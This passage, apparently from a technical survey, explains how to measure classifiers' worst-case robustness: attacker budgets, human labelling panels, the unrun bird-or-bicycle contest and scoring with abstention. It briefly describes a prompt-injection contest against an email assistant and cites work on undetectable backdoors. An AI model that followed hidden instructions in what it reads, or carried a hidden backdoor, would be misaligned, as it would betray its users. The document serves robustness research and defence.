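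These times also depend on the attackers. The hired writers tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the stronger versions, while the researchers used the same tool to find more blatant injuries. In the main comparison, Ziegler and colleagues divided the total time spent by the number of successes, so time spent without success still counted. Averaging only the successful attempts would make the classifier look easier to break than it is.

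The search method can matter even more than the person searching. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested programs that control a simulated humanoid body and counted a fall as a failure. With random starting positions, the median program fell once in about 110,000 attempts, while a guided search found a fall after 33. The guided search used a second network, trained to predict falls with data from earlier, clumsier versions of the same program. For each attempt, it drew many random starting positions and tried only the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall.

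Random testing took about 77 hours to find a fall, while the guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Both chose from the same ordinary starting positions, so the whole gain came from which positions the guided search chose. The method relies on earlier versions failing in similar ways to the final one, so it could miss kinds of failure that the earlier versions never showed.

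A crude search can also find errors quickly. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across images of handwritten digits and gave them to a classifier that nobody had yet broken within its own perturbation limit. They needed a median of 6 queries to find an error. "Tries to first error" therefore depends on both the classifier and the search method, and a report should name both.

**Success within a budget.** A tester can also fix the attacker's resources and report how often the attacker succeeds. For inputs drawn at random, the formula for the test set attack gives the answer directly. For systems with random outputs, Jones and colleagues define the aggregate risk of n queries with individual failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ as

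1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent, although no single query looks dangerous. One study reports this aggregate risk and also the largest individual probability of failure, which is more informative when an attacker can repeat the best query. The study used 900 test queries to forecast the result for 90,000, and 86 percent of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies, so these forecasts are weak evidence about attackers who do.

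*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measures risk as the chance that at least one of n new queries has a failure probability above some level τ, which equals 1 − P(failure probability ≤ τ)ⁿ. For a classifier with fixed outputs, this again reduces to 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

No such formula exists for an attacker who learns from each try, so the tester has to run the attack. For example, 20 people might each get eight hours and a copy of the classifier. If 3 of them find a confident error, the success rate is 15 percent for attackers of that kind with that budget. This rate is usually the most useful graded measure because it automatically includes failed attempts and is reported with the kind of attacker and budget it applies to.

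**Weighted loss.** UtilityBench assigns different penalties to different errors, and a tester can do the same for the worst case. If w(x) is the penalty for a confident error on input x, the tester can replace the worst-case risk with the largest w(x) among the classifier's confident errors. Suppose the penalty is 100 for mistaking a person for an empty road and 1 for mistaking a plastic bag for a person. A vision system that makes only the second mistake then scores 1, while one that makes both scores 100, although both have an unweighted worst-case risk of 1. The tester still has to find the error with the largest penalty.

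Goodfellow also proposes weighting by how often an attacker is present. If that share is a, the expected error is

(1 − a) × ordinary error + a × error under attack.

In one comparison under a perturbation limit, a defended image classifier had a lower expected error than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. For an unrestricted attacker with unlimited time, the error under attack is 1 for every classifier that has any confident error, so only ordinary error distinguishes these classifiers. Replacing the error under attack with the attacker's success rate given realistic resources makes expected error useful for comparing them again.

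### Why a failed search never proves zero risk

One confirmed confident error proves that the worst-case risk is 1. If a search finds none, the risk may be 0, or the search may have missed an error. In their paper on weak attacks, Uesato and colleagues show that any one attack gives only a lower bound on the true adversarial risk. They call the gap between that bound and the true risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

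A classifier's accuracy under one attack can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy. One defence for photographs kept 75 percent accuracy under its original attack, but a stronger search reduced that to 0. Both tests used the same classifier and perturbation limit, so the first result was due to the weakness of the attack.

However many random tests a classifier passes, its worst-case risk could still be 1 because of a single image that the source of the test images would almost never produce. Checking every image is impossible, because there are 256⁵²⁴⁴¹ possible images even at a small size. Examining the classifier itself doesn't always work either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a classifier can have an adversarial example close to every input even though no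 efficient test can distinguish it from a robust classifier.

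## Deciding which inputs are unambiguous

An unrestricted attack has no labelled original image, so people have to label each submitted image to determine whether the classifier got it wrong. A program can't do this for them, because one that labelled every such image correctly could be used as the classifier.

As a shortcut, Dunn and colleagues provisionally used the digit they had requested from their image generator as the correct label. But if the generator draws an 8 when a 3 was requested, a classifier that correctly answers "8" appears to be wrong. Crowd workers checked for this problem. They confirmed the requested digit in 80 percent of the apparent errors when the generator had been trained to fool the classifier, but in only 66 percent when it had not.

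The label of an original image doesn't always determine the right label for an altered copy. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks that changed no pixel of a small photograph by more than 8 steps out of 255, a standard limit. One altered picture of a house looked like a road to most people as well as to the classifier, and an altered picture of the sea looked like a mountain.

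### The bird-or-bicycle protocol

Brown and colleagues planned to show every submitted image to at least three paid labellers. Each labeller first says whether the image contains a bird, or a depiction of one, anywhere in it, and then answers the same question about a bicycle. The options are "definitely yes", "definitely no" and two "not sure" answers, one leaning yes and the other leaning no. Choosing a "definitely" option also means the labeller is confident that nobody else on the panel will guess the opposite.

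The labeller then marks the pixels of the largest bird or bicycle and answers three more questions about it. An image counts as unambiguous only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Every labeller answers "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other.
- The largest object fills at least half the image.
- The whole object is inside the frame.
- Nothing covers any part of it.
- It is a real, live bird or a real bicycle, not a painting, toy, sculpture or other depiction. Photorealistic computer renderings are acceptable.

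The first condition rules out images that contain both classes. For example, it excludes a photograph of a bicycle with a cartoon bird on its bell, because the right answer to both opening questions is yes.

A defender who finds an accepted image ambiguous can appeal to a review board of researchers who helped organise the contest. The board can ask more people to label the image or decide for itself. Attackers can appeal against a rejection only in exceptional cases, since they can usually upload a similar image instead. If the board overrules the labellers, it must publicly explain why. The organisers also publish every image with each labeller's ID and answers.

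Before a defence could win, the board would also recheck every attack to confirm that the rejected images were invalid, because one wrongly rejected image could be the only known confident error.

### What a strict rule leaves out

The rule favours defenders for good reason. A single accepted image is enough to defeat a classifier, so mistakenly accepting one ambiguous image can undo months of work. If a clear image is mistakenly rejected, the attacker usually just has to upload another.

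Uploading another image doesn't help, though, when the rule excludes a whole kind of image. A sparrow behind a twig, a heron on the far side of a lake and a bicycle with its back wheel outside the frame all fail, although nobody would confuse them with the other class. The half-image condition may also be harder for bicycles to meet than for birds, because much of the area inside a bicycle's outline is empty and the instructions don't specify whether to mark the gaps between the spokes.

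Deployed systems routinely receive such images. For example, a car's vision system has to recognise cyclists half hidden by parked vans. Because the strict rule permits fewer inputs, a classifier can have a worst-case risk of 0 under it and still make confident errors on images that anyone could label.

A tester could use the labellers' answers to count errors separately on images that met every condition and on images where everyone agreed about the class but the object was too small, cropped, partly covered or only a depiction. The first count is fairer for deciding whether a defence has lost, and the two together better indicate what will happen in use.

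### How often a unanimous panel is wrong

Worst-case risk treats the panel's label as correct by definition, so a panel can only be "wrong" by some other standard. For an ordinary photograph, that standard is what was in front of the camera. An edited or computer-generated image may have no such standard. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) calls it philosophically difficult to define the real class of a picture that doesn't show a real object. The best available standard is then what a larger panel would say after a longer look.

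Suppose three labellers each confidently give the wrong class on 1 percent of images, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three are wrong about a given image is 0.01³, or one in a million.

Now suppose that one image in 1,000 contains an illusion that fools each labeller half the time. On the other 999, each labeller is wrong 0.95 percent of the time, so the average is still 1 percent. The chance of a unanimous mistake becomes

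0.999 × 0.0095³ + 0.001 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.000126,

or about 1 in 8,000. Almost all of it comes from the illusions. An attacker who knows how to find them will submit nothing else, and the panel will be unanimously wrong about one in eight. After five such submissions, the attacker has a 49 percent chance that at least one has got through.

A larger panel helps, since ten labellers would all fall for one of these illusions only about once in 1,000 times. But it would also reject more clear images. If each labeller hesitates over 2 percent of clear images, a panel of three accepts 94 percent of them and a panel of ten accepts 82 percent. A sensible compromise is to have three people screen everything and call in seven more only for images that would defeat a classifier, since there should be few of those. If an illusion fools 99 percent of people, however, even ten labellers will all be wrong about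 90 percent of the time.

### Evidence that adversarial images affect people

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether such illusions exist. They altered pictures from three pairs of classes (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage) so that ten neural networks would mistake each picture for the other class in its pair. The networks had an extra first layer that imitated the blurring in the human eye. No pixel changed by more than 32 out of 255. The changes were visible, but anyone with time to look could still tell the class.

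The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and then chose between the two classes. As a control, the researchers turned the added pattern upside down before applying it, which kept its strength but broke its alignment with the picture. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the aligned pattern than with the flipped one, as were 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 for the vegetables.

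A second test used pictures that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog. People who had to choose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog", picked the attacker's class more often than chance in all three pairs, so the alterations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

Labellers on a panel have much longer than 63 milliseconds. Several of the same researchers removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). Fifty people took as long as they liked to tell cats from dogs, and were wrong on 13.5 percent of the altered pictures and 8.9 percent of the controls. If those mistakes were independent, three people would all be wrong on 0.25 percent of the altered pictures and 0.07 percent of the controls. The researchers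 acknowledge that the aligned pattern may simply have covered important parts of the animal.

The experiments also included much smaller changes. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture, such as an omelette, and picked the one that looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, people's choices matched the attack's prediction 52 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. The choices of a neural network that wasn't used to make the pictures matched it 85.3 percent of the time. When people classified a single picture instead, they made few errors even with changes of 16 steps.

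Small changes to an image influence people's judgments but don't usually make them mislabel it. Some pictures swayed separate groups of participants, which is more worrying for a panel because an attacker could test images on a private group and submit only those that fooled it.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced far larger effects. They designed their image changes using networks trained to resist small changes, because the changes that fool these networks tend to look meaningful to people. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal classes. With the largest changes in the main tests, about 90 percent of answers did not match the original class. When the changes targeted a particular class, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Varying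 the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

These changes were small compared with the distance between two unrelated photographs, but they averaged roughly 20 steps out of 255 and were ten times the limit used to train the network. It is also debatable whether they fooled anyone. If a picture of a dog now has the features of a cat, "cat" may be the right answer. An unrestricted test can handle this because the panel labels the changed picture, whereas a test that kept the old label would count a correct answer as an error.

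Other researchers disagree about how similarly people and machines interpret adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give, even for images that resemble television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak. They attributed much of it to educated guesses based on features such as colour and on the short list of possible answers. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell close to chance.

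Labellers who must pick one of two answers will guess, and those who know that an image is an attack may try to work out how the classifier would label it. In the bird-or-bicycle task, labellers say only what the photo contains and may answer "not sure". The experiments by Elsayed, Veerabadran, Gaziv and their colleagues all forced a choice, so their error rates are probably higher than those of a panel that may decline to answer.

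### How well people agree about attack images

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on agreement. The researchers used an image generator to search for pictures that two classifiers labelled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". All the classifiers had been trained to resist small changes. Sixty people then judged 1,008 of the pictures with no time limit, ten people to each picture. They chose between the two labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

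Any two people agreed 81.3 percent of the time on average. From this figure it is possible to work out how a panel of three would have done. With two labels to choose from, either all three pairs of labellers agree or exactly one pair does, so the share of unanimous panels is

(3 × 0.813 − 1) / 2 ≈ 72 percent.

Some of those panels would have been unanimous by chance. If ten people split seven to three over a picture, three of them picked at random will all agree 30 percent of the time.

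Asking for certainty helps, but when participants said they were certain, their answer still failed to match the majority of the other nine about 7 percent of the time. If three certain labellers each had an independent 7 percent chance of being wrong, they would all be wrong about once in 3,000 images rather than once in a million. The bird-or-bicycle wording may do better, because it asks labellers to consider whether anyone else would disagree.

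An attacker can still fool the classifiers after the ambiguous pictures are discarded. On pictures that all ten people labelled the same way, each of the four classifiers agreed with them only 45 to 55 percent of the time. The two classifiers behind each picture always disagreed about it, so whenever the people were unanimous, at least one of the two was wrong. None of the four could abstain, so the study doesn't show how many of these mistakes a confidence threshold would have prevented.

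### Other definitions of a valid attack

The bird-or-bicycle rule is much stricter than the definition that Dunn and colleagues use, which accepts any recognisable input. *SCOOTER* instead starts from an original image that the classifier gets right and sets three conditions for the altered version:

1. The label that people most often give is the same as before.
2. The classifier gives a different label.
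3. People rate the altered images as no more modified-looking than the originals, within a stated tolerance.

The first condition is looser than the bird-or-bicycle rule, because the most common label doesn't have to be unanimous. The third is stricter, because Brown and colleagues allow images that look edited.

| Definition | Needs an original image? | Clear cartoon of a bird | Clear bird in an obviously recoloured photo |
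|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | No | Invalid | Valid if it meets the other conditions |
| Dunn and colleagues | No | Valid | Valid |
| *SCOOTER* | Yes | Valid only if the originals are similar cartoons | Invalid |

Many papers on such attacks say that people can't see the changes. *SCOOTER* tested six published attacks on a classifier trained to resist small changes. Three recolour a photograph, and three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. After tests for colour-blindness and comprehension, 346 participants each rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

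The researchers used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of real and altered images are within 0.2 points of each other. They chose this over an ordinary test for a difference, which can miss a real difference when the study is too small.

| Attack | Method | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
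| SemAdv | Recolouring | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolouring | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Recolouring | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

None of the six attacks passed. AdvPP came closest, but its gap was more than five times the tolerance, and it fooled the classifier on only 8 percent of images. NCF fooled the classifier most often, and its images looked the least natural. Subtler changes might have fooled a less robust classifier, so the gaps could be smaller with one.

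An attack that fails this test can still be harmful. A bright red lizard is still a lizard, so a classifier that labels it as something else has made an error. Appearance matters when a person, such as a moderator, will see the image before the system acts on it, but it doesn't affect worst-case risk, which depends only on whether the class is clear.

Participants judged only whether each image looked modified, so their ratings also don't show whether the altered images kept their labels. This is a concern for ACA, which produces new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object abstractly. Measuring confident errors with these images would still require a panel to label them.

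Human ratings cost about £215 per attack, so the researchers also tried GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which cost about $5. It gave negative ratings to around 90 percent of the altered images from four of the attacks, but to only 61 percent from ACA and 29 percent from AdvPP. Newer models may do better. But a model that labels attack images is itself a classifier, and an attacker can look for images that fool both it and the system under test. Such a model could help decide which submissions people see first, but people would still have to label every image that might count as a confident error.

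## Running an open attack contest

A panel can label whatever attackers submit, but the test also needs attackers who try hard. Researchers have little reason to want their own defence to fail, so an open contest pays outsiders to attack it. Brown and colleagues designed such a contest, the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge, around the bird-or-bicycle task. The organisers ran a warm-up, but the contest itself apparently never opened, so nobody has tried out its rules.

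### The rules

A defender submits a classifier that returns "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", along with its training code, the code that runs it and the trained network. Attackers receive all of this, which is much more than other contests gave them. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, describes a two-sided contest from 2018 in which attackers saw only the model's final decision.

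The contest that Brown and colleagues proposed would have worked like this:

1. A team submits a defence. If it is eligible, the organisers publish it by the end of the following week.
2. Someone "stakes" the defence by putting up a small cash prize for breaking it. Every few weeks a review board stakes the defences it thinks could win, and a team may also stake its own.
3. Attackers upload images at any time, up to ten a day per team.
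4. At the end of each Friday, the organisers publish the week's images and send them to the labellers.
5. If every labeller finds an image valid and the classifier gave it the wrong label, the defence has lost. One image is enough. Teams that break the same defence in the same week share the prize.
6. The first staked defence to last 90 days wins half of the total prize pool. The other half pays for the attackers' prizes.

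Ten images a day for 90 days is 900 images per team, or 2,700 judgements from a panel of three. The cap therefore limits the cost of labelling, but it hardly restricts attackers who have a copy of the classifier. Weekly publication also helps them, because over 90 days they can learn from about twelve rounds of other teams' attempts, including the failures.

A team that stakes money on its own defence loses the stake if someone breaks the defence and gets it back otherwise. This may not discourage weak entries. For example, with a $1,000 stake and a $50,000 prize for the defender, a team makes money on average if its defence has more than a 2 percent chance of surviving.

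New defences must also withstand every attack image that anyone has submitted before. This stops a team from re-entering a broken defence unchanged. However, the organisers publish the old images and let defenders use any mechanism for abstaining, so a defence could easily satisfy the rule by storing those images and abstaining on them.

### Three versions of the eligibility rule

The paper describes the test on private photographs in three different ways. The main text requires 80 percent accuracy, one appendix lets the classifier abstain on at most 20 percent of the photographs, and another requires "perfect accuracy on 80%" of them.

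The third wording most naturally means that the classifier must give an answer for at least 80 percent of the photographs and get none of those answers wrong. The table applies all three wordings to a set of 1,000 photographs, half of them birds.

| System | Correct | Wrong | No answer | 80% accuracy | Abstains on at most 20% | Perfect on 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "bird" | 500 | 500 | 0 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
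| Strict threshold | 796 | 4 | 200 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Lenient threshold | 891 | 9 | 100 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| No errors | 800 | 0 | 200 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Any system that meets the third wording also meets the first, and any system that meets the first meets the second. The second is far too weak on its own, because a program can meet it without using the picture at all.

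Only the third wording fits the aim of the contest. The lenient classifier passes the 80 percent accuracy test but mislabels 9 of every 1,000 ordinary photographs, so an attacker who submitted new photographs at random would break it after about 111 tries on average. Even requiring a perfect result on 800 answers is a weak test, because a classifier with a selective risk of 0.375 percent could pass it, and the attacker would then need about 333 photographs on average.

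A team could also submit many slightly different classifiers and use the results to work out which photographs the private set contained, or at least to tune its classifier to them. For this reason, the organisers reserved the right to run extra tests, citing a 2015 case in which another AI competition barred a team from the Chinese company Baidu.

### The warm-up

Before offering prizes, the organisers wanted proof that some classifier could withstand a few known attacks. GitHub's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the project's own page, lists three:

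- **Spatial attack, 1,000 images.** A program shifts and rotates each image, trying every combination on a grid until one fools the classifier.
- **SPSA, 1,000 images.** The attack makes small random changes, sees how the classifier's scores respond, and uses this to estimate which direction to push the pixels. A perturbation limit caps the change to each pixel.
- **Boundary attack, 100 images.** This one needs only the classifier's decision. It moves along the boundary between "bird" and "bicycle", looking for a wrongly labelled image as close as possible to the original. The limit applies to the total change across the image.

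The attack methods were the same for every entry, but they ran separately against each classifier, so the images differed. The leaderboard also has a column for common corruptions, such as blur and noise. All leaderboard figures are accuracy at 80 percent coverage.

| Defence | Date | Clean | Corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network, trained on ImageNet | Sept 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
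| Undefended network, trained on the contest's images | Oct 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 (Zhang and Li) | Jan 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (Qin and Uesato) | Dec 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two undefended networks came from Google Brain, the research group that ran the challenge. The one trained on ImageNet performed well on rotations and corruptions, probably because its training data included a far wider range of photographs, but that wider range gave almost no protection against the two pixel attacks.

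A second leaderboard, for two kinds of handwritten digit, shows the opposite gap. A network trained to resist small pixel changes scored 19.6 percent against SPSA and an undefended network scored 0, but both scored 0 against the spatial attack.

For their entry, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato took a network already trained on ImageNet and continued with adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. According to *Unrestricted Adversarial Challenge*, the notes published with their code, the ImageNet network had been trained with a "local linearity regularizer", which penalises a network when its loss near a training image departs from a linear function of the pixels. This is meant to keep the network from developing a jagged loss that makes attacks fail without removing the errors.

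### What 80 percent coverage meant for attack images

In the contest, a defence could have abstained on every attack image. This was not possible in the warm-up, where entries returned a score for each class and the evaluation code calculated coverage separately for each attack. At 80 percent coverage, it divided the confident errors by 80 percent of that attack's images. For SPSA that means 800 answers, so the undefended ImageNet network got about 13 right and 787 wrong.

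Fixing the coverage for each attack means the abstention threshold can differ between attacks. A deployed classifier has one threshold, and using that same threshold for every attack can give quite different results.

Suppose a network labels 850 of 1,000 attacked images correctly and 150 wrongly, and all 1,000 confidence scores are above its deployment threshold. If the 150 errors have the lowest scores, the leaderboard drops them along with 50 correct answers and shows 100 percent accuracy, but the deployed classifier would make 150 confident errors.

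The rule can also be too harsh. Suppose another network is right about 700 attacked images and has very low scores on the other 300. In practice it would abstain on all 300 and make no errors. Under the leaderboard's rule, it must answer 100 of them, and if those answers are wrong its accuracy falls to 87.5 percent.

Qin and Uesato's 100 percent therefore shows that there were no errors among the most confident four-fifths of answers to each attack. It doesn't show how a single threshold would have performed, and the result for the boundary attack rests on few images. Even with no errors, 80 to 100 answers leave room for a true error rate of 3 to 4 percent under that same attack. (The published boundary scores don't quite fit the stated rule either. With 80 answers, each is worth 1.25 points, which can't produce 4.0 or 8.0 percent.)

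### A defence that beats the attacks without being robust

The organisers expected entries that would beat the fixed attacks without solving the problem, and they published an example as a warning. Their "uninteresting" defence adds a little random noise to each image before an existing network classifies it, then replaces the network's scores with 1 for the winning class and 0 for the other.

The noise defeats the boundary attack because the boundary moves slightly every time the attack queries the classifier. The rounded scores defeat SPSA because a small change to the image almost never changes a score, so the attack can't estimate a gradient. Together, the noise and rounding completely stopped both pixel attacks. They don't help against the spatial attack, which tries every rotation and shift.

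Rounding the scores and adding noise does not improve the underlying network. An attacker who can read the code would delete the rounding step, run the search on the original scores, and look for an image that the network still misclassifies under most of the noise. Rounding also makes abstention harder, because every answer gets a score of 1 and the scores no longer distinguish doubtful answers from the rest.

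Real defences can fail for subtler reasons. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the designers had tried to test them with attacks tailored to each defence. A perfect score against three attacks that the designer knew in advance was a sensible entry requirement for the contest, but it is much weaker evidence than any of those designers had, and is little evidence of worst-case risk.

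### Whether the contest ever ran

Brown and Olsson announced in September 2018 that the full contest, with prizes for attackers and defenders, would follow once the community had conclusively beaten the fixed attacks. Qin and Uesato's entry appeared to meet that condition fifteen months later. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying the entry with their advisory board and preparing to launch the contest.

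That is their last status report. Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry for the project, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, dates the last code change to 17 September 2020 and lists the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as the owner. The repository that Brown and colleagues created had not changed since then as of December 2025, and its front page still describes the contest as upcoming.

It lists no staked defence, successful attack or prize winner. The organisers never set the size of the prize pool, and they don't seem to have announced a cancellation or explained why they stopped. The only reasonable conclusion is that the full contest never ran. The warm-up did produce results, but only against fixed attacks. There are no results for any classifier against the unrestricted attackers the contest was meant to attract.

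### Later contests

In 2021, Alibaba and Tsinghua University organised the contest that was, by name, the closest successor to the 2018 proposal. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) report 3,007 submissions from around a hundred teams in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*. The contest differed from the 2018 proposal in nearly every respect that matters for confident errors.

| | 2018 proposal | 2021 competition |
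|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Attackers and defenders | Attackers only |
| Attackers' access | Complete | Little information about the target networks |
| Permitted images | Any clear bird or bicycle | Altered versions of given ImageNet photographs |
| Abstention | Yes | No |
| Human check | Unanimous panel of at least three | Majority of five |
| Outcome | One error defeats a defence | Attacks earn points for success and image quality |

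In the first two stages, a program multiplied an attack's success rate by two measures of the altered images, one for how natural they looked as a collection and one for how closely each resembled its original. Chen and colleagues included the second measure mainly to stop contestants from submitting suitable photographs they had found online. They considered that practice meaningless for a competition about methods for altering images, although it was a valid attack under the 2018 proposal.

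For the final, the organisers ran each team's attack program on 5,000 private photographs. Five people compared each successful image with its original, voted on whether the content was still the same, and rated its quality on a five-level scale. Each image could earn at most 1 point, so the maximum score was 5,000. The winning team scored 2,210 and the runner-up 2,114.

The winners also reported average quality scores of 2.85 out of 5 for their own images and 2.3 for the runner-up's. Combined with the totals, these scores imply that the winning attack fooled the target network on about 78 percent of the photographs and the runner-up's on about 92 percent, so the winners came first because their images looked better.

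The winning method was also an ordinary attack with a perturbation limit. For each photograph, the team built an altered image using one group of eight networks, raising the limit through 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 steps out of 255 until a second group of eight gave the correct label a probability below 1 percent. This suggested that the image would also fool the unseen target. Because the score included image quality and resemblance to the original, small pixel changes were the sensible choice, so the competition provides little evidence about attacks that use new photographs, composites or renderings.

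Contests with free-form inputs are now more common for language models. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) invited teams to attack an email assistant by writing messages with hidden instructions. The contest was due to run for six weeks with a $10,000 prize pool, and Microsoft said it might extend the deadline if too many levels remained unsolved. A program can check whether an assistant carried out an instruction, so a contest like this avoids the labelling panel that the bird-or-bicycle contest needed.

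### What 90 unbroken days would show

If a defence had lasted 90 days, the hours that attackers spent on it would have mattered more than the number of days. Suppose attackers find an error once every H hours of work on average, at a steady rate. The chance that they find none in T hours is then e^(−T/H). Setting this chance to 5 percent gives a lower limit of about T/3 for H, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for error-free tests.

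A defence can be said to have "survived 90 days" after very different amounts of attack effort. If twenty teams each worked ten hours a week for the 90 days, they would spend about 2,570 hours, and the limit would be about 860 hours per error. If one team gave up after 20 hours, the limit would be under 7 hours per error.

Assuming a steady rate is generous, because attackers may need weeks to understand a new defence and then break it in an afternoon. The count also doesn't reflect methods that nobody has thought of yet. The limit applies to attackers of similar skill using similar methods.

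Prize money affects how many hours people spend. Someone who values their time at $50 an hour has no financial reason to spend more than 20 hours on a $1,000 prize, or even that long if others might win it first or share it. Researchers also compete for reputation. Tianchi's rules page for the 2021 competition, *CVPR-2021 AIC Phase VI Track2*, lists a first prize of $20,000. The hundred or so teams averaged about 30 submissions each over ten weeks. A few hundred dollars for breaking one defence might have attracted far less effort.

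The gap between the two sides' prizes also creates an incentive to collude. An attacker who finds an error earns a small prize, while the defender stands to win half the pool, so the defender could afford to pay the attacker more to stay silent than the contest pays for the error. The review board could withhold prizes for cheating, but only if it discovered the payment. Larger prizes for attackers would reduce this incentive.

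A slow defence could also outlast a fast one with exactly the same errors, unless attackers rented many processors or built a quicker copy. The rules allow a defence to process only one image a minute on a single graphics processor. At that speed, a million tries would take nearly two years, compared with 17 minutes against a fast classifier.

Picking a winner from many defences also creates a selection effect, as trying many thresholds on the same data does. If the organisers staked twenty flawed defences and each had a 5 percent chance of lasting 90 days by luck, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one lasted. The winner's record would look just as clean as that of a defence with no errors. A fresh round of attacks on the winner alone, with a larger prize, would be a much better test than the first 90 days.

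Even so, a contest like this would provide better evidence than a designer's own tests if the organisers published the number of teams, roughly how many hours they worked, the prize for a break and the number of defences staked. They should also publish the share of valid attack images that the winning classifier answered, since a classifier could win by declining nearly all of them.

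## Scoring small-perturbation attacks when the classifier may abstain

Most published tests keep the perturbation limit so that each altered image inherits the label of its original. They therefore need no labelling panel and can be much larger. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) ran up to 84 separate searches on each of 1,000 test images. A panel of three would have needed about 252,000 judgements to label the results of one such test.

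Limiting the size of the perturbation still leaves open how to score an abstention. Suppose a classifier labels the original image correctly and abstains on an altered copy. The attacker hasn't caused a confident error but has stopped the classifier from labeling the image. Researchers have counted this outcome as a failure, a success, or something in between.

### Counting abstentions under attack

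The formula given earlier for robust error extends to abstaining classifiers in two common ways. Standard robust error keeps the formula unchanged, so an image passes only if the classifier labels every permitted version correctly, and any abstention is a failure. Under robust error with detection, the classifier must label the original correctly but may abstain on any altered version:

robust error with detection = average over test images of the larger of 1[f(x) ≠ y] and max over x′ of 1[f(x′) ≠ y and f(x′) ≠ abstain].

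As before, y is the correct label of the test image x, and x′ is any version of x within the perturbation limit ε, including x itself. The table shows both measures for 100 test images.

| Images | What happens within the limit | Standard robust error | Robust error with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Every version gets the correct label | Pass | Pass |
| 20 | The original gets the correct label, and some changes cause an abstention but none a wrong label | Fail | Pass |
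| 16 | The original gets the correct label, but some change causes a wrong label | Fail | Fail |
| 4 | The original gets a wrong label or no answer | Fail | Fail |
| Total error | | 40% | 20% |

Adding an abstention rule to an existing classifier can never lower its standard robust error, because that metric counts an abstention as a failure, just like a wrong answer. Replacing a wrong answer with an abstention can lower robust error with detection, and the bird-or-bicycle rules also rewarded it.

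### Thresholds and the worst case for each image

Stutz and colleagues used a third measure, designed for classifiers that abstain below a confidence threshold τ. Their confidence-thresholded robust error divides one count of test images by another:

- numerator: images with at least one permitted version that gets a wrong label and a score of at least τ
- denominator: images with at least one permitted version that gets any label and a score of at least τ

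If the 4 clean failures in the example are wrong answers, this error is 20/100, or 20 percent. If the classifier abstains on those 4 images and on every permitted change to them, they drop out of both counts and the error is 16/96, or about 17 percent. Like selective risk, the measure excludes inputs that the classifier never answers. A classifier that answered one easy image correctly and abstained on everything else would score 0 percent, but its robust error with detection would be 99 percent.

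To rule this out, Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier still answers 99 percent of the clean images that it labels correctly. They chose it using 1,000 images that they didn't use to measure error. None of these images were attacked, so the threshold doesn't depend on which attack the tester runs.

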